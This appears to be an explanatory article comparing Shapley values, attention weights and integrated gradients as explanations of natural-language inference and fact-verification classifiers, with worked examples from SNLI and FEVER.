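# Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients as explanations of natural-language inference and fact-verification models

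## Sentence-pair classifiers and what a feature explanation claims

Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients are *attribution methods*, which score each part of an input, such as a word in a text, by how much it mattered to a model's output. Researchers use them to study language models whose workings are otherwise opaque. The three often disagree about the same model and the same sentence, and some disagreement is to be expected because they define importance differently. The disagreement is harder to resolve when the classifier compares two texts, as in natural-language inference and fact verification.

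### The two tasks

Natural-language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, stands to another, the premise. The hypothesis may follow from the premise (entailment), it may conflict with the premise (contradiction), or the premise may leave it open (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, released the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which holds about 570,000 such pairs. Crowd workers saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one certain to be true of it, one that could be true, and one certain to be false. The old caption became the premise and each new one a hypothesis. One pair from the corpus has this premise:

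> A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people.

Its hypothesis is:

> A man is driving down a lonely road.

All five people who labelled the pair chose contradiction. Both sentences could be true if a race car started up in front of a crowd while another man drove down another road. The label depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same scene, which Bowman and colleagues encouraged by having the workers write about a single photo. Of the roughly 57,000 pairs for which the team collected four extra labels, only 58% were labelled unanimously, and about 2% had no majority label.

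In fact verification, the evidence serves as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 claims, for this task. Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, for instance by negating a claim or swapping in a different entity. In a separate round, annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information, and for the first two labels they also recorded the Wikipedia sentences that justified their choice.

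One supported claim reads "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." Its evidence is a sentence from one article that places the riots in Los Angeles County and a sentence from another that gives that county as the most populous in the country. A sentence describing Kauai as Hawaiian refutes the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai. Thorne and colleagues wanted annotators to label "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough information" when given only a sentence about her being a Colombian singer, since a person can hold two citizenships.

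The full FEVER task includes finding the evidence. Work on explanations usually skips that step and gives the classifier the evidence sentences along with the claim, which makes the task much like NLI. In *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) mapped supported to entailment, refuted to contradiction, and not enough information to neutral. Claims with the last label have no annotated evidence, so they used a retrieval system to collect sentences close to the claim.

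### From two texts to a label

BERT, a language model from 2018, is a typical classifier for both tasks. It works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The two texts enter as a single sequence, with a special classification token at the front and a separator between them. Each token becomes an *embedding*, a vector of numbers that the model learned in training. A further embedding marks whether the token belongs to the first text or the second (*Comparing BERT against traditional machine learning text classification*, 2020).

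The sequence then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from the other tokens. *Explicit Pairwise Word Interaction Modeling Improves Pretrained Transformers* (2019) describes this mechanism as unconstrained, in that any word can attend to any other word in either sentence. So "lonely" and "crowd" can affect each other's vectors from the first layer on.

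After the last layer, the model uses the vector $\mathbf{c}$ that belongs to the classification token. Each label $k$ has its own weight vector $\mathbf{w}_k$, and the dot product of the two is the label's *logit*, its raw score:

$$s_k = \mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{c} = \sum_i w_{k,i}\, c_i$$

The softmax function turns the three logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{s_k} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$, and the model predicts the label with the highest probability.

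The parameters come from two rounds of training. In pre-training, the model learns from a large body of unlabelled text, partly by filling in masked words. *Fine-tuning* then adjusts these parameters on labelled examples of one task. *BERT* (2018) recommends adjusting all the parameters together, from the embeddings to the output layer.

The three attribution methods use different parts of the classifier. Shapley values need only the input tokens and the output. Integrated gradients need the path from the embeddings to the output, and attention weights come directly from the self-attention layers.

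### What a score claims, and about what

A heat-map colours the words of a sentence by their scores. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats a heat-map as a claim that some parts of the input were more relevant than others to the model's decision. One can test this claim by erasing the supposedly important words and checking whether the prediction changes. The paper also reports that the field relies on the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other when it uses heat-maps, but it does not endorse this assumption.

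A feature explanation describes the model, which may have learned spurious patterns from its training data. In FEVER, claims containing a negation are disproportionately refuted ones. Because of such patterns, a system given only the claim can do as well as one also given the evidence, as Schuster and colleagues found in 2019 (recounted in *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery*, 2022). *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) notes a similar weakness in SNLI, where some vocabulary appears mostly in one class. If a fact-verification model labels a claim as refuted simply because it contains "not", a heat-map that puts all its weight on "not" and none on the evidence will describe the model correctly, even though it will look absurd to a fact-checker.

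A list of single words can explain a fair amount of a sentiment classifier's behaviour. "Dull" usually counts against a film whatever else the review contains, and when words do combine, as in "not good", they are often side by side. In the race-car pair, however, "lonely" counts towards contradiction because the other sentence contains "crowd". The word has no particular tendency towards contradiction, and beside a premise about a solitary driver in the desert it would count towards entailment.

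A list of feature scores can lose information about how words interact. Suppose two models both give contradiction a probability of 1 when "crowd" and "lonely" are present and 0 when both are missing. In model A each word adds 0.5 by itself, while in model B neither word has any effect without the other. A method that divides credit evenly between words with symmetrical roles will score both words 0.5 in both models, even though only model B compares the two sentences. Deleting "lonely" would reveal the difference, because the probability would drop to 0.5 in A and to 0 in B.

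Ray Choudhury and colleagues conjecture that explanations for sentence-pair tasks should capture interactions between the two texts, which is the argument for scoring combinations of words. They seem right to offer this only as a conjecture, because when a fine-tuned classifier relies on a claim-only shortcut, there are no such interactions to capture.

 The caution is warranted, because whether a given model compares its two texts at all is something that only experiments can establish.

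### Tokens, token pairs and span pairs

Explanations for text pairs take three forms. A *token explanation* scores and ranks single tokens. A *token-pair explanation* ranks pairs of tokens, one from each text. A *span-pair explanation* ranks pairs of phrases, one from each text, where each phrase is an unbroken run of tokens. The entries below are handmade examples for the race-car pair, and the counts treat each of its 21 words as one token.

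| Form | Possible top entries | Number of possible entries |
|---|---|---|
| Token explanation | "lonely"; "crowd" | 13 + 8 = 21 |
| Token-pair explanation | ("crowd", "lonely"); ("starts", "driving") | 13 × 8 = 104 |
| Span-pair explanation | ("a crowd of people", "a lonely road") | 91 × 36 = 3,276 |

The last row counts every unbroken run of words in each sentence. Scoring all these runs would be wasteful because most are useless fragments, such as "of a crowd of", so methods for span pairs build phrases from token-pair scores.

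Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, works through the Rodney King claim in the same way. A token explanation might list "Rodney", "California" and "USA", which leaves the reader to guess how they connect. A token-pair explanation might match "USA" with "California". A span-pair explanation might match "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County", which is closer to a reason. But the claim holds only because two evidence sentences mention the same county, and pairs that run between claim and evidence cannot show a link within the evidence. Ray Choudhury and colleagues ran into the same limit when they collected human explanations, and discarded the 16.8% of FEVER instances with more than one evidence sentence per claim.

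The forms of explanation also differ in how much text they include. The top entry of a token explanation is one word, while the span pair in the table contains seven. Spans therefore have an advantage in any test that gives higher scores for covering more of the input, unless the experimenter equalises the amount of text.

### Three standards for a good explanation

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. *Human agreement* is the overlap between the tokens an explanation highlights and those that human annotators marked as reasons for the label. *Simulatability* is how well an observer who sees the explanation can predict the model's output.

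Nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because there is no list of the model's real reasons to compare an explanation against. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed two indirect measures for a benchmark that includes both SNLI and FEVER. *Comprehensiveness* tests whether the model's confidence in its prediction falls when the experimenter removes the highlighted tokens, as it should if they mattered. *Sufficiency* tests whether the model keeps its prediction when only the highlighted tokens remain.

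An explanation's agreement with human highlights does not establish that the model relied on the highlighted words, so DeYoung and colleagues classify agreement as a measure of plausibility. The usual highlights for SNLI come from *e-SNLI* (2018), whose annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence for a contradiction, at least one premise word for an entailment, and only hypothesis words for a neutral pair. But no model can tell that a hypothesis goes beyond the premise without using the premise. An accurate explanation of a neutral prediction could therefore highlight premise words and receive a lower agreement score.

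An explanation can also help people predict a model's output without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights describe how the model works. Their example concerns users who judge whether an output is correct, but the same method would work for users who predict the model's label. If the system highlighted an early word for entailment and a late word for contradiction, an observer could read off the label without knowing why the model predicted it.

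### The comparison by Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein

Most studies of these methods compare only explanations of the same form. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared all three forms on the same models and inputs. They measured faithfulness, human agreement, simulatability and complexity, which is lower when a few entries hold most of the total score.

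They tested each of three methods on single tokens, token pairs and span pairs. For single tokens, they used Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients. For token pairs, they used a two-token version of each: bivariate Shapley values, the attention weights between the two tokens, and layer-wise attention attribution, which applies the idea of integrated gradients to the attention links between tokens. For span pairs, they used a clustering algorithm to group each method's token-pair scores into phrases. With two datasets and two models, this gives 36 sets of explanations and, on each measure, 12 comparisons between the three forms.

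To compare the explanation types fairly, Sun and colleagues match the number of tokens in each. They count the distinct tokens in the top span pairs for an input, then take entries from the token and token-pair lists until they reach the same number. If the top span pair were ("a crowd of people", "a lonely road"), the token explanation would get its seven highest-ranked tokens. This equalizes the amount of text, but seven scattered words and two phrases may still differ in how easily an observer can use them.

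The explained models are BERT-base, with 12 encoder layers, and BART-base, with six encoder and six decoder layers. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each dataset. The models' F1 scores on the test sets (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here on a scale of 0 to 100) were as follows.

| Model | SNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 88.4 | 89.5 |
| BART-base | 85.4 | 84.9 |

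All four models misclassify a fair number of inputs, and the explanations have to account for those predictions as well as the correct ones. Likewise, an observer in the simulatability test has to predict the model's label even when that label is wrong.

The version of SNLI that Sun and colleagues used has about 549,000 training pairs, and FEVER has about 145,000, but they generated explanations for only 4,000 instances from each of the training, development and test splits. They limited the number because the explanations, especially Shapley values, require a lot of computation. An exact Shapley value depends on the model's output for every subset of the input tokens, and the 21 words of the race-car pair have about two million subsets. Approximations use fewer subsets but still require considerable computation. Sun and colleagues also excluded larger decoder-only models, the type behind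 most chatbots, because of the computation required. They had another reason to use small open models, which was that integrated gradients and attention weights both require access to the model's internals, and a provider who sells only the outputs does not supply that access.

The study also used SNLI and FEVER for a practical reason, since they were the only datasets with human annotations of interactions between the two texts. Ray Choudhury and colleagues had collected these annotations for 3,865 SNLI pairs and 3,206 FEVER pairs, with three annotators per pair. Sun reprinted the study in her July 2026 doctoral thesis with its scientific content unchanged, so the published figures remain the team's account of the comparison.

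## How Shapley values score a token

A token's Shapley value is the average change in a model's output when that token is added to the input, taken over every order in which the tokens could be added one at a time. Lloyd Shapley proposed the idea in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, apply it to language models by treating each token as a player and some quality of the prediction, such as the model's confidence, as the payoff. A *coalition* is any subset of the tokens. To find its payoff, one replaces all the other tokens with something that should have no effect, such as an embedding of zeros, and runs the model.

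### Two words and two orders of arrival

Suppose we can remove only two words from the race-car pair, "crowd" in the premise (x) and "lonely" in the hypothesis (y). Let $f$ be the model's score for contradiction. The values here are invented.

| Words present | $f$ |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "crowd" | 0 |
| "lonely" | 1 |
| both | 5 |

"Lonely" raises the score a little by itself, perhaps because the word is common in the contradictions the model trained on. Most of the score depends on both words being present.

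If "crowd" joins first, it adds 0 and "lonely" then adds 5. If "lonely" joins first, it adds 1 and "crowd" then adds 4. The Shapley value of "crowd" is therefore (0 + 4)/2 = 2, and that of "lonely" is (5 + 1)/2 = 3.

One can also get the same numbers by separating what each word contributes alone from what the two add together. Alone, the words contribute 0 and 1, which leaves 4 points that appear only when both are present. As *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains, the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members, so each word gets 2 of those points on top of what it contributes alone. "Crowd" therefore gets two fifths of the credit, even though it contributes nothing by itself.

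For a set $N$ of $n$ tokens, the value of token $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change that token $i$ makes when it joins coalition $S$. The fraction in front of it is the share of all $n!$ token orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Those members can be arranged in $|S|!$ orders, and the tokens after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ orders. Since $i$ is equally likely to be in any position, the total weight is the same for every coalition size, $1/n$. In the full race-car pair, which has 21 words, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/21, and the 184,756 possible coalitions of ten words together also have a weight of 1/21.

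The formula works for any output, and the choice of output affects the result. Suppose all three logits start at 0, and two words each add 2 to the contradiction logit without changing the others. Their effects on the logit are independent. But the softmax probability of contradiction rises from 0.33 to 0.79 with one word and only to 0.96 with both, so they look partly redundant on the probability scale.

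### The axioms

People usually justify using Shapley values by citing four properties. *Efficiency* means that the scores add up to $f(N) - f(\varnothing)$, the output for the full input minus the output for the empty one (2 + 3 = 5 in the example). *Symmetry* means that two tokens get the same score if adding either one to any coalition that contains neither changes the output by the same amount. A *null player*, a token that never changes the output, scores zero. *Additivity* means that a token's score for the sum of two models' outputs is the sum of its scores for each model.

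No other way of dividing the payoff satisfies all four. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives the same values from a slightly different list of properties, including consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a token contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, the token's score must not fall. Lundberg and Lee named the scores SHAP, the name most software uses.

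Compare the simpler method of deleting one token at a time and recording the drop in the output. Deleting "crowd" costs 4 points and deleting "lonely" costs 5, a total of 9 for an output of only 5, because this method counts the interaction twice. It fails in the other direction when tokens are redundant. If either "crowd" or "people" were enough to establish that the scene is busy, deleting just one of them would change nothing and both would score zero. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that the Shapley values of two such tokens would be equal and above zero. (They also prove that attention weights cannot be Shapley values, except in a degenerate case.)

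### Scores for pairs of tokens

Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*, developed Bivariate Shapley, the variant that Sun and colleagues used for token pairs. It scores token $i$ given token $j$ by keeping only the coalitions that already contain $j$:

$$\phi_{i \mid j} = \sum_{\substack{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\} \\ j \in S}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

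In the two-word example, only one coalition remains for each word. "Crowd" adds 4 to the coalition that contains "lonely", with a weight of 1/2, so its score given "lonely" is 2. "Lonely" adds 5 to the coalition that contains "crowd", with the same weight, so its score given "crowd" is 2.5. Each score is half of the word's effect when the other word is present, because the weights come from the ordinary formula and cover only half of the orders.

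Masoomi and colleagues wanted the two directions to differ. In one of their examples, a neural network classified the film review "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful" as negative. An ordinary Shapley explanation lists "surprisingly" as an important word that pushes the prediction towards positive. The bivariate scores show that "surprisingly" has no influence once "worst" is present, but "worst" keeps its influence when "surprisingly" is present. "Worst" and "awful" each cancel the other's influence, so either word is redundant when the other is present.

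Sun and colleagues averaged the scores for the two directions to get one score per pair, such as 2.25 for "crowd" and "lonely". They used the separate directional scores only as input to the clustering algorithm that builds span pairs. The average is convenient for ranking pairs, but it doesn't show whether one word makes the other redundant or each has a moderate influence on the other.

A pair can also score high when the model did not compare its two words. A direct measure of interaction is $f(x,y) - f(x) - f(y) + f(\varnothing)$, which is 4 in the example and 0 for any model that only adds up the effects of its words. Bivariate Shapley still gives each pair in such a model a score equal to a quarter of the sum of the two words' separate effects. In the fact-verification model that refutes any claim containing "not", whatever the evidence, every pair made of "not" and an evidence word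 gets the same positive score, and these pairs fill the top of the list. To a reader, the model would seem to have compared the claim with the evidence, although it did not.

### The cost of exact values

An exact calculation requires running the model once for each of the $2^n$ coalitions. At 1,000 runs a second, that would take about 35 minutes for the race-car pair and about 36,000 years for a claim and evidence totaling 50 tokens.

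The obvious remedy is to sample random orders, add the tokens in each order, and record the change each token makes when added. Averages over many orders approach the true Shapley values, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders. In the two-word example, the contribution of "crowd" is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, so a hundred sampled orders give a standard error of 0.2, and reducing it to 0.02 takes ten thousand. Sampling can also get the ranking wrong. With ten orders, there is a 17% chance that "crowd" wrongly ranks above "lonely". Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that the error bounds for such estimates can be quite loose in practice.

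### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's method, Kernel SHAP, gets more information from each run of the model by estimating all the scores together in a regression. Sun and colleagues used it for both single tokens and token pairs.

1. Draw a sample of masks. A mask $z$ is a list of $n$ ones and zeros, with a one for every token to keep.
2. For each mask, replace the tokens marked zero and run the model on the result.
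3. Give each mask a weight that depends on how many tokens it keeps, written $|z|$:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

4. Fit the linear function $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ to the recorded outputs by weighted least squares. The coefficient $\phi_i$ is the score of token $i$.

The weight is infinite for the mask that keeps nothing and the mask that keeps everything, so $g$ has to match the model exactly on those two inputs, which guarantees efficiency. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights and every possible mask in the regression, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

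The two-word example is small enough to check by hand. The empty input forces $\phi_0 = 0$ and the full input forces $\phi_x + \phi_y = 5$. The two remaining masks keep one word each and have a weight of 1/2, so the regression minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\phi_x - 0)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\phi_y - 1)^2$$

Substituting $\phi_y = 5 - \phi_x$ gives a minimum at $\phi_x = 2$ and $\phi_y = 3$, as before. The fit is poor. It predicts 2 for "crowd" alone, where the model output 0, and 3 for "lonely" alone, where the model output 1. The two errors add up to the 4 points of interaction, which no sum of single-word scores can represent.

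The weights are very uneven for longer inputs. With 21 tokens, a mask that keeps or removes only one token has about 92,000 times the weight of a mask that keeps ten. But masks that keep about half the tokens are so numerous that they still matter in total.

Using every mask would again take $2^n$ runs, so Kernel SHAP is only practical with a sample of masks, and its scores are then estimates too. Lundberg and Lee tested how much these estimates vary by repeating each one 200 times on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 out of 100. Kernel SHAP reached a given accuracy with fewer runs of the model than sampling orders, especially when they added a penalty that discourages large coefficients. Decision trees are much simpler than BERT, but Masoomi and colleagues timed both approaches on film reviews of up to 400 features. Their bivariate scores took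 207 seconds per review by sampling orders and 1.9 seconds with Kernel SHAP, which was slightly less accurate.

Shapley estimates from different samples of masks can rank the same tokens differently. Some of the disagreement between Shapley values and another attribution method may therefore be sampling noise. Measuring how much requires repeating the Shapley estimate on the same inputs.

### What a model does with half a sentence

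Except for the run on the full pair, every run in these calculations uses a text with holes in it. A mask that keeps about half of the race-car pair might leave this premise and hypothesis:

> A ___ race ___ starts ___ in ___ of ___ crowd ___ people
>
> ___ man ___ ___ down a lonely ___

BERT learned to fill in masked words during pre-training, but it was fine-tuned on pairs of whole sentences, and it is hard to say what label the fragments above should get. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that this is a general fault of methods that change some features and hold the others fixed. Their example is a model trained on two quantities and their product. Varying the product while holding the two quantities fixed creates an input that could never occur. The model's output for that input depends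 on how the model extrapolates, yet it counts towards the explanation of an ordinary input. Kumar and colleagues also describe an attack by Slack and colleagues (2020) that exploits this weakness. The attackers built models that discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the unrealistic ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

When a mask hides the whole premise of a sentence pair, the model's output might come from a shortcut that it also uses on complete pairs, or it might be a reaction to a strange input. The 1 point that "lonely" gets alone in the example could have either cause, and the Shapley value does not distinguish between them.

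One could fill the holes left by removed tokens with plausible words and average the model's output over many fillings. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values through this kind of average, the expected output given the remaining features. But Kernel SHAP estimates it by assuming that the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not. Accounting for the dependence between words would require a second language model to write the fillings, and the scores would then partly describe that model. They could also credit a token that the classifier does not use, such as "people", because it makes the missing word "crowd" easier to guess. Kumar and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether this is a defect, since credit for indirect influence can also reveal that a model uses a harmless-looking feature as a stand-in for a protected one.

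The scores depend on what replaces the missing tokens. Suppose a different replacement for "crowd" still makes the premise sound rather busy, so the output with "lonely" alone is 3 instead of 1. "Crowd" now scores 1 and "lonely" scores 4, although the model and the full input have not changed. Integrated gradients similarly depend on a baseline input. In describing their Shapley scores, Sun and colleagues do not say what they put in place of a removed token, but their faithfulness tests use mask tokens. If the Shapley scores did too, those tests would somewhat favour them, because both would use the same kind of masked input.

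Scores also depend on what counts as one token. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of a feature changes every feature's score, even though the model behaves as before. In the two-word example, suppose the tokenizer splits "lonely" into two pieces, and either piece is enough for the model to recognise the word. Their formulas then give each piece a score of 1.17 and "crowd" a score of 2.67. "Crowd" moves from second place to first and outscores the two pieces of "lonely" combined.

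### Whether the axioms make a good explanation

The axioms guarantee that a scoring rule is internally consistent, but not that its scores are informative. Kumar and colleagues are particularly doubtful about additivity. Without this axiom, Shapley values would not be the only scores that satisfy the others, but it concerns the sum of two games, which people rarely want explained. Additivity suits models that are themselves sums, but for other models the scores can be uninformative. For example, if a model multiplies its features together, and the features are independent and average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, even if one is far larger than the rest.

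Three papers from 2023 make a more serious objection, based on logic. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero Shapley value and a relevant one can have a value of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one.

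A small example shows how this happens. A model has two yes-or-no inputs, $a$ and $b$, and outputs 0 when $a$ is no and $b$ is yes, and 1 otherwise. In the case being explained, both inputs are yes, so the output is 1. Knowing $a$ is enough to guarantee that output but knowing $b$ is not, so $b$ is irrelevant by the definition above. But if all four combinations are equally likely, the expected output is 0.75 before either input is known, and it falls to 0.5 when only $b$ is known. If $a$ is already known, learning $b$ changes nothing. The Shapley value of $b$ is the average of these two changes, −0.25 and 0, which is −0.125.

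*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that the whole approach is fundamentally flawed, and suggests that one cause is that the formula counts sets of features an explanation should exclude. That conclusion seems too strong. In the small case, $b$ plays no part in guaranteeing the output, but it does change the expected output when $a$ is unknown, and the Shapley value averages over cases where $a$ is known and cases where it is not. The calculation is correct for what it measures, but the papers do show that nobody should read a Shapley ranking as a list of the words that were enough to secure a label.

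There is some evidence that people find Shapley values natural. Lundberg and Lee gave participants the complete rules of simple scoring systems and asked them to divide the credit for a score. In one system, a patient's sickness score is 0 with neither fever nor cough, 5 with only one of them, and 2 with both. For a patient with both symptoms, participants' answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with two rival methods.

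The same example also shows why this kind of agreement is a weak test. Each symptom has a Shapley value of (5 − 3)/2 = 1, so someone who saw only these values would expect the sickness score to drop if the fever went away, but it would rise from 2 to 5. The participants could not make that mistake because they already knew the rules, whereas people who use an explanation usually do not. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Weerts and colleagues that found no evidence that SHAP helped users judge whether predictions were correct. They also cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP scores and still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use.

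Shapley values account for the difference between the model's output for the full input and its output for an empty one. A person who questions a contradiction label more likely wants to know why the model did not choose neutral, and scores for the contradiction output alone do not explain that.

### Cheaper estimates, and interactions, for longer texts

Recent work has tried to reduce the number of runs while also recovering the interactions. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-word scores rate "never" and "fails" as positive, although only their combination is. Earlier methods for scoring interactions had to go through all combinations up to a chosen size, which limited them to about 20 inputs, whereas SPEX can handle about 1,000.

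It does so by rewriting the model's output as a sum over sets of tokens:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\,F(T)$$

There is one coefficient $F(T)$ for every set $T$, so computing all of them saves no work. In the two-word example, the coefficients are 1.5 for the empty set, −1 for "crowd", −1.5 for "lonely" and 1 for the pair. Multiplying the two single-word coefficients by −2 gives back the Shapley values, 2 and 3, while the coefficient for the pair records the interaction separately. In trained models, nearly all the coefficients have been observed to be close to zero, and the large ones belong to small sets. Kang and colleagues choose their masks using an error-correcting code, of the kind that recovers messages from noisy channels, which lets them find the few large coefficients without searching all the sets.

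SPEX still requires tens of thousands of runs per input. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this by a factor of about ten with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large set of tokens has a large coefficient, the sets made by removing one token usually do too. This held more than 80% of the time in samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, since a tree splits on one token and then on another within each branch. ProxySPEX therefore runs the language model on random masks, trains a collection of small trees to imitate the outputs, and computes the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the trees' accuracy. A formula then converts the coefficients into Shapley values without running the language model again.

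Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times $n \log_2 n$ masks for an input with $n$ features. For the race-car pair this would be roughly 180 to 740 runs instead of two million, although the pair is shorter than any input in their experiments, which had at least 60 features. They measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output on new random masks, and ProxySPEX did about 15% to 25% better than a linear regression on single features. Ordinary SHAP scores do worse than that regression, and Butler and colleagues report that in the earlier SPEX experiments these scores were less accurate than always guessing the average output. The test probably puts SHAP at a disadvantage, because random masks remove about half of the tokens, and Kernel SHAP has to fit the empty and the full input exactly, which makes it less accurate on the inputs in between.

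Both methods replace missing words with a mask token and are evaluated on masked inputs, so the objection about unrealistic text applies to them as much as to Kernel SHAP. Their experiments covered sentiment, question answering and image captioning, but not natural-language inference or fact verification. One of their datasets, HotpotQA, resembles the FEVER problem of evidence spread over several sentences, because its questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Kang and colleagues found that the interactions SPEX identified between sentences in HotpotQA matched the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

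## How integrated gradients score a token

Integrated gradients score a token by how strongly the model's output responds to it while the whole input changes gradually from an empty baseline into the real text. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and found that 20 to 300 gradient computations per input were usually enough, so the method requires much less computation than exact Shapley values.

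### Why a single gradient misleads

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one number in the input changes slightly. Standard software computes it for every number in the input at once, so it is a quick first guess at importance. But it describes the model only very close to the input, where the output may have levelled off.

Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient explanation gives $x$ a score of zero, even though $x$ is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

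In a sentence-pair classifier, "crowd" and "people" can together push an internal unit far past the point where it stops responding. A small change to either word then has almost no effect, so both get gradients near zero, and a less important word that acts on a more responsive unit ranks above them. The softmax also flattens out when the model is confident, but this shrinks every token's gradient by the same factor and does not change their ranking.

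### The path from baseline to input

The remedy is to collect gradients all the way from a baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$. In a language model both are lists of embeddings, one vector per token, and the path between them is a straight line. Halfway along, every token's vector is the midpoint between its baseline vector and its real one. The score for dimension $d$ of token $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_{i,d} = (x_{i,d} - x'_{i,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_{i,d}}\, d\alpha$$

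Here $F$ is the output to explain, such as the probability of contradiction, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered. The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front is how far the input moves from the baseline in that dimension. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

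This result is an instance of *completeness*, the property that all the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Completeness follows from the chain rule, by which the output's rate of change at each point on the path is the sum of every dimension's gradient times the distance that dimension travels. Adding up these rates along the path gives the total change. Completeness corresponds to the efficiency property of Shapley values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness makes the size and sign of a score meaningful. A score of 0.3 accounts for 0.3 units of the change in the output, whereas a gradient of 0.3 only gives the output's slope at one point.

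### The two-word example again

The table of outputs that gave Shapley values of 2 for "crowd" and 3 for "lonely" covers only whole words, present or absent. Integrated gradients also need the outputs in between. Treat each word as a single number, $x$ for "crowd" and $y$ for "lonely", with 0 for the baseline and 1 for the real word. One function with the right values at all four corners is

$$f(x,y) = 4xy^2 + y$$

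Its gradient is $4y^2$ for $x$ and $8xy + 1$ for $y$. On the straight path both words equal $\alpha$, so the scores are

$$\mathrm{IG}_x = \int_0^1 4\alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac{4}{3}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_y = \int_0^1 (8\alpha^2 + 1)\, d\alpha = \tfrac{11}{3}$$

The scores add up to 5, as completeness requires, but "lonely" now has almost three times the score of "crowd". Other functions with the same four corner values produce different scores.

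| Output between the corners | Integrated gradients, "crowd" | Integrated gradients, "lonely" | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4xy + y$ | 2 | 3 | 2 and 3 |
| $4xy^2 + y$ | 4/3 | 11/3 | 2 and 3 |
| $4x^2y + y$ | 8/3 | 7/3 | 2 and 3 |

In the last row, "crowd" even scores higher than "lonely". All three models would give the same output as each other for any real or masked sentence. They differ only at points such as $x = y = 0.5$, where each word is halfway to its baseline and the input doesn't correspond to any sentence. So the two methods can disagree about a model even when both calculations are exact. A faithfulness test that masks whole words can't distinguish the three models, because it only uses inputs where each word is either fully present or fully masked.

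### The Aumann-Shapley value

Integrated gradients are nevertheless closely related to Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients correspond to the Aumann-Shapley method, which economists use to divide a project's cost among participants who can each demand any amount of the project. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes integrated gradients as an extension of Shapley values from discrete to continuous variables.

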